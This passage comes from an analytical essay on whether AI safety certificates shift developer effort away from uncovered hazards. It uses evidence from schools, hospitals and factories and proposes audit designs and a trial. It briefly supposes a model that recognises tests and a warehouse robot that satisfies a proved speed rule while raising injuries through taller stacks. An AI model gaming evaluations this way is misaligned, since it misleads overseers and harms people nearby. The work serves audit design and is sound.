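The certificate does net harm only if the part in brackets is negative, which happens when r is below −s/(1 − s).

### The break-even ratio

Suppose a certificate covers 30% of expected harm and the developer cuts that part by 40%. Total harm falls by 19% if r is 0.25, but rises by 2% if r is −0.5. A buyer who assumed the certificate applied to the whole system would expect a 40% fall in both cases. The table repeats the calculation for a certificate that covers 70% of the harm, and adds the lowest and highest ratios that field studies found for a different output.

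| Transfer ratio | Total harm if the certificate covers 30% | Total harm if it covers 70% |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Rises 44% | Falls 4% |
| −0.5 | Rises 2% | Falls 22% |
| 0 | Falls 12% | Falls 28% |
| 0.25 | Falls 19% | Falls 31% |
| 0.7 | Falls 32% | Falls 36% |
| Break-even ratio | −0.43 | −2.33 |

With 70% coverage, the certificate reduces total harm at every ratio in the table. With 30%, it could greatly reduce harm or greatly increase it, or do anything in between. Broad coverage therefore reduces the risk that comes from not knowing r. But s is a share of harm, so a certificate that covers seven hazards out of ten has a low s if most of the danger comes from the other three. Nobody has good estimates of how likely the worst AI accidents are, which makes s hard to estimate too.

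The ratios from schools and hospitals give a range to test, but they are not estimates of r. Most are in other units, so a gain of 0.25 standard deviations in maths, for example, can't be read as a 25% cut. The ratio for the Chinese factories depends heavily on how one expresses quality. The ratios also describe people who get tired, care about their pupils or worry about being caught.

The formula also assumes that the cut in covered harm is real. When researchers independently checked reported gains, they found at most about 40% of the reported gain. If a developer reports a 40% cut but only 35% of it is real, the same share as for the fuel use of European cars, covered harm falls by 14%. With 30% coverage and no carry-over, total harm falls by about 4%.

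A developer that can choose which properties to certify may also pick those its system already has, much as a training centre might pick applicants who would have found work anyway. In that case m is close to zero and the certificate changes nothing about the system, though buyers may still trust the system more.

### How far AI developers resemble teachers and hospitals

Effort substitution occurs only when some resource is scarce, and in AI safety that resource is probably expert time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the developers of the most advanced AI systems, estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of these systems. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has between 21 and 50. Developers have more people, but a researcher who spends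 a month preparing evidence for a certificate cannot spend that month on another hazard. A rich company can hire more staff, much as some Florida schools under pressure added teaching hours, but it cannot quickly hire experts who have not yet been trained.

Certificates also need criteria that developers can know in advance, because otherwise nobody could compare companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use predefined criteria, but they warn that companies may then work towards the criteria instead of safety. They also recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses, which would make audit results matter more commercially. Developers now mostly take part voluntarily. If a certificate brings in little business, a company has little reason to neglect anything else to earn it, but also little reason to improve.

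The best argument against the analogy is that a mathematical proof, unlike an exam, covers every situation in its world model, so a developer cannot pass by preparing for the likely questions. If the world model is accurate, nothing like score inflation should occur for the proven property.

But a proved property can hold while the system causes harm through a variable the world model leaves out. Suppose the warehouse robot's developer trains it to deliver as many boxes an hour as possible without breaking its rule about speed near people. The robot makes up the time it loses to the rule by carrying taller stacks. The world model tracks positions and speeds, but not the height of the stacks. The proof is still correct and collisions fall by 40%, but injuries from falling boxes rise by 20%, a transfer ratio of −0.5.

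Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that the world model include everything relevant to the specification would not prevent this, because the height of a stack is irrelevant to a rule about speed. The developer would have to add a rule about falling boxes to the specification. It could do so after the first few injuries, but for rarer and more serious harms that may be too late.

Safety work may also be complementary. If a company builds a good system for logging what its model does, staff can use the logs to investigate fraud, cyberattacks and discrimination. This argument is stronger when a certificate requires such general tools than when a company can pass with a narrow fix, such as a filter that blocks questions about one type of weapon. A certificate could also help some of the work it doesn't cover and draw effort away from the rest, as Advancing Quality seems to have done in English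 hospitals.

Computer security hints at how this might work in AI. Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security certification as mature and widely adopted, but say outsiders pay much less attention to threats specific to AI, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or tampering with its training data. This could mean that effort follows the available certificates, but the difference may also arise because conventional security is an older field. The comparison also covers only outside scrutiny, not how much developers spend on each threat.

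Finally, software is easier to retest than a factory is to reinspect. An evaluator can run thousands of tests on an exact copy of a model at any hour, and more frequent monitoring seems to have reduced the gaming of American air-pollution limits. However, running the same test more often does not make it cover more, and a model may recognise the test. Developers also change their systems often, sometimes without giving outside evaluators early access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. A company's security practices and its decisions about when to release a model cannot be rerun at all.

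The analogy therefore works best for certificates based on company procedures or predictable tests, and least well for a proof about a simple component in a well-understood setting, such as the robot's brakes. Even there, it applies to how the developer treats everything the proof leaves out.

### Audit items inside the test

A certifier could make its criteria less predictable without making them secret. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposed mixing audit questions into the high-stakes test. Pupils answer the audit questions on the same day as the rest of the test and with the same reason to try hard, which removes two weaknesses of a separate audit test.

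They give every skill two weights. The test weight is how much the score changes when a pupil gets better at that skill, and the inference weight is how much the skill matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Scores can become inflated when the two weights differ. Hazards in an AI certificate have the same two weights, since a hazard can count heavily towards passing but contribute little to expected harm.

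Some audit questions cover content that the ordinary test omits, while others present familiar content in an unfamiliar style. For example, if the graphs on a maths test always slope upwards, an audit question might use one that slopes downwards. When pupils improve much more on the ordinary questions than on the audit questions, their scores on the ordinary test are probably inflated.

Deciding when to add the audit questions is harder. If the test includes them from the first year, the test maker can put the audit and regular questions on the same scale before anyone has practised for either. But the test maker must then guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and a fixed set of audit questions soon becomes predictable. Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several sets at the start and alternating them.

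Alternatively, the test maker can wait a few years, read the test-preparation books and write questions that avoid the tricks they teach, but by then scores may already be inflated. Test makers compare one year with another by repeating some questions. If pupils have practised those questions, gains from practice will look like learning, so new audit questions will seem harder than they are and the estimate of inflation will be too low. The remaining two designs combine early and late audit questions, or give both kinds of question to pupils elsewhere whose schools are not subject to the test.

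*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, on maths tests in three grades where researchers had already documented inflation. The audit questions worked as expected in many cases, but there were also a number of null results. The gap between ordinary and audit questions was related to factors earlier research had linked to test preparation, such as school poverty and whether a pupil had scored just below the pass mark the year before. The trials tested whether audit questions could detect inflation, so they do not show whether teachers would coach less if they knew such questions were coming.

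The method would suit AI systems. Suppose that before certification a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of dangerous requests. Afterwards it does so for 4% of requests worded like those in the published criteria, but for 8% of requests with the same aim and new wording. The developer could claim a 60% cut, although the cut on reworded requests is only 20%. A certifier could give both kinds of request to models from companies that did not seek the certificate, to check whether the new wording is simply harder to handle. Schools have little to gain from letting their pupils be tested for such a comparison, but anyone with access to a rival's model could test it.

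AI evaluators already use private test sets, which partly serve this purpose. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on the questions, and that evaluators plant marked data that would later reveal whether a model had trained on the questions. There is little evidence on whether private tests change how developers divide their effort.

### Surprise visits and rotating scope

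Certifiers can also check at unpredictable times. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, one hospital's performance rose before a scheduled inspection and dropped immediately after it. Nearly half of the measures had a significantly worse trend after the inspection, and only 4% had a better one.

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), a randomised trial in Denmark, found no advantage in surprise inspections. The researchers gave 23 public hospitals a date for a meeting with inspectors and let them assume that the inspection would take place over the two days before it. Inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. On the main group of indicators, they judged that hospitals fully met the standard 96.4% of the time on expected visits and 95.9% on surprise visits. Across all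 113 indicators, the estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the trial probably rules out the five-point difference it was designed to detect.

The trial is a weak test of gaming, however, because the hospitals had little to gain by gaming it. The results were confidential and did not affect accreditation, so managers who expected a visit may not have prepared for it. In that case, inspectors saw both groups on an ordinary day. The hospitals also already met nearly all the standards. Australia reached a different conclusion after its own trial in 2017 and now requires short-notice inspections at all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. This evidence suggests that surprise inspections are worthwhile mainly when a great deal depends on the result.

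Rotating the scope would also keep the developer from predicting which hazards will be checked. Suppose a certifier can examine only three of ten equally serious hazards. If it examines the same three every year, the certificate gives the developer no reason to work on the other seven. If it draws three by lot after the developer's work is finished, each hazard has a 30% chance of being checked. As with surprise checks on a factory's smoke, this works only if the penalty is large enough, which here means that failing a check must cost the developer more than about 3.3 times what it saves by neglecting the hazard.

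There is little direct evidence on rotation. The nearest equivalent is Koretz and Béguin's alternating sets of questions, which stay within one subject. Rotation also has drawbacks for AI, because the certifier would need experts on all ten hazards and two companies' certificates from the same year might cover different things. Rotation suits tests better than proofs, which can take too long to produce on request. The annual audits in Illinois will not use rotation, because the law fixes their subject. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry when they find something worrying, which would make audits somewhat less predictable.

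### Who chooses the auditor

Independent assignment of auditors has the best trial evidence. The new audit system in Gujarat cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though random assignment was only one part of that system.

AI audits do not work this way yet. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies and philanthropists generally fund the assessors, and that companies have a lot of power over the terms. An assessor that publishes an embarrassing result may lose access to the next model. Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could pay instead, but Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of these because there is little evidence on which works. The EU's rule that the European Commission appoints the assessor for some systems is the closest to the Gujarat model, but its duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

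The small number of leading developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other industries, a common rule of thumb is that an auditor's independence is in doubt if one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% from each. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from.

Honest auditors prevent false figures, so the covered improvement is real, but they do not change what the certificate covers. If r is below the break-even ratio, better audits could even increase total harm. At 30% coverage and r = −0.5, for example, total harm would rise by 0.7% if covered harm really fell by 14%, and by 2% if it fell by 40%. A certifier that makes its audits stricter therefore has more reason to widen their coverage too.

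### Weaker rewards, tracking and disclosure

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that a measure which misses a lot of valuable work should carry a weaker reward. For certificates, though, if a weaker reward reduces m without changing the ratio r, it shrinks the certificate's effect whether that effect is good or bad. At 30% coverage, halving m turns a 2% rise in total harm into a 1% rise if r is −0.5, but it also turns a 19% fall into a 9.5% fall if r is 0.25. Weakening the reward is therefore a precaution against a very low r, but it gives up some of the reduction in harm if r turns out to be positive.

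The field evidence is similarly divided. Physicians in Quebec spent longer on each service after their fees per service were cut, but when Britain stopped paying family doctors for particular checks, recorded rates of those checks fell. A certifier can avoid some of this trade-off by limiting the reward to what the certificate covers. The EU's presumption of conformity does this in principle, because it applies only to the legal duties the certificate covers. A government that bought any certified system, whatever the certificate covered, would give a much broader reward.

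The evidence better supports tracking what the certificate leaves out. In the Chinese factories, a bonus for quantity did not harm quality on tasks where managers could observe quality. Tracking need not involve penalties, and the stakes should arguably stay low so that the figures remain trustworthy.

The gaps in AI assessment are fairly easy to identify. Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessors with access to confidential information concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. These assessors pay much less attention to how companies use AI internally or make decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues propose also covering social harms, such as addiction to AI or chatbots that encourage self-harm. Some American states require developers to report serious incidents, but the developers write the reports, and fear of bad publicity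 gives them a reason to leave things out. Hospital records, insurance claims and complaints to consumer agencies would be harder for a developer to influence.

The easiest of these measures is to state plainly what the certificate does not cover. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report list the risks the auditor examined and those it left out, with the reasons, including any case where the company refused access. The report should also give the auditor's level of confidence and the conditions under which the findings would no longer apply. Current practice falls well short of this because most assessments take place under confidential contracts.

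Such a statement would not change r, but if buyers read it, it could stop them from expecting a 40% reduction when they are getting 19%. That matters if the certificate leads them to use the system more. With harm per use down 19%, a rise in use of more than about 23% would leave total harm higher than before, although the extra use would also have benefits.

### A study that would measure the ratio

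To measure r, researchers would need to compare what happens to uncovered hazards at developers that seek a certificate and at developers that do not. There are too few leading AI companies for a randomised trial, but one might be possible among the many smaller firms that build products such as hiring tools or customer-service agents on top of other companies' models.

Suppose 60 such firms apply for a new certificate. Thirty, chosen by lottery, start at once, and the other 30 wait a year. The researchers list 20 hazards and use a second lottery to choose six for each firm's certificate to cover. Each firm knows its own six and agrees to outside testing in general, but does not know which other hazards the researchers are tracking.

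Before the lottery and a year later, outside evaluators test all 20 hazards at all 60 firms, using new questions each time. The firms also record how many staff hours and how much computing they devote to each hazard, and how often customers report problems. If, compared with the waiting firms, failures fall by 40% on covered hazards and by 10% on uncovered hazards, r is 0.25. The staff records would help explain the result. A firm that moved people off uncovered hazards has substituted effort, even if its test results have not got worse yet.

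The study would not have to be very precise to be useful. If a certificate covers 30% of harm and cuts that harm by 40%, total harm stays the same when uncovered harm rises by 17%. A trial that could rule out a rise of that size would settle whether such a certificate does net harm, even if it could not distinguish a ratio of 0 from one of 0.3.

The trial would measure failures in tests, which are only a stand-in for harm, and no trial of this size could observe a rare catastrophe. The waiting firms might copy what the certified ones learned, which would hide some of the carry-over. They might also start preparing early because they know their turn is coming. Small firms that build on someone else's model may respond differently from the companies that train the largest models.

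For those companies, the best opportunity is the start of the Illinois audits in January 2028. Researchers would have to track covered and uncovered hazards at each company over time and project the pre-audit trends forward, as Doran and colleagues did with British doctors, and the results would be open to the same doubts as that study's. Comparing states would not help, because the same developers operate in all of them. Researchers would also need several measurements from before the audits start, so they would have to begin collecting them in 2027.
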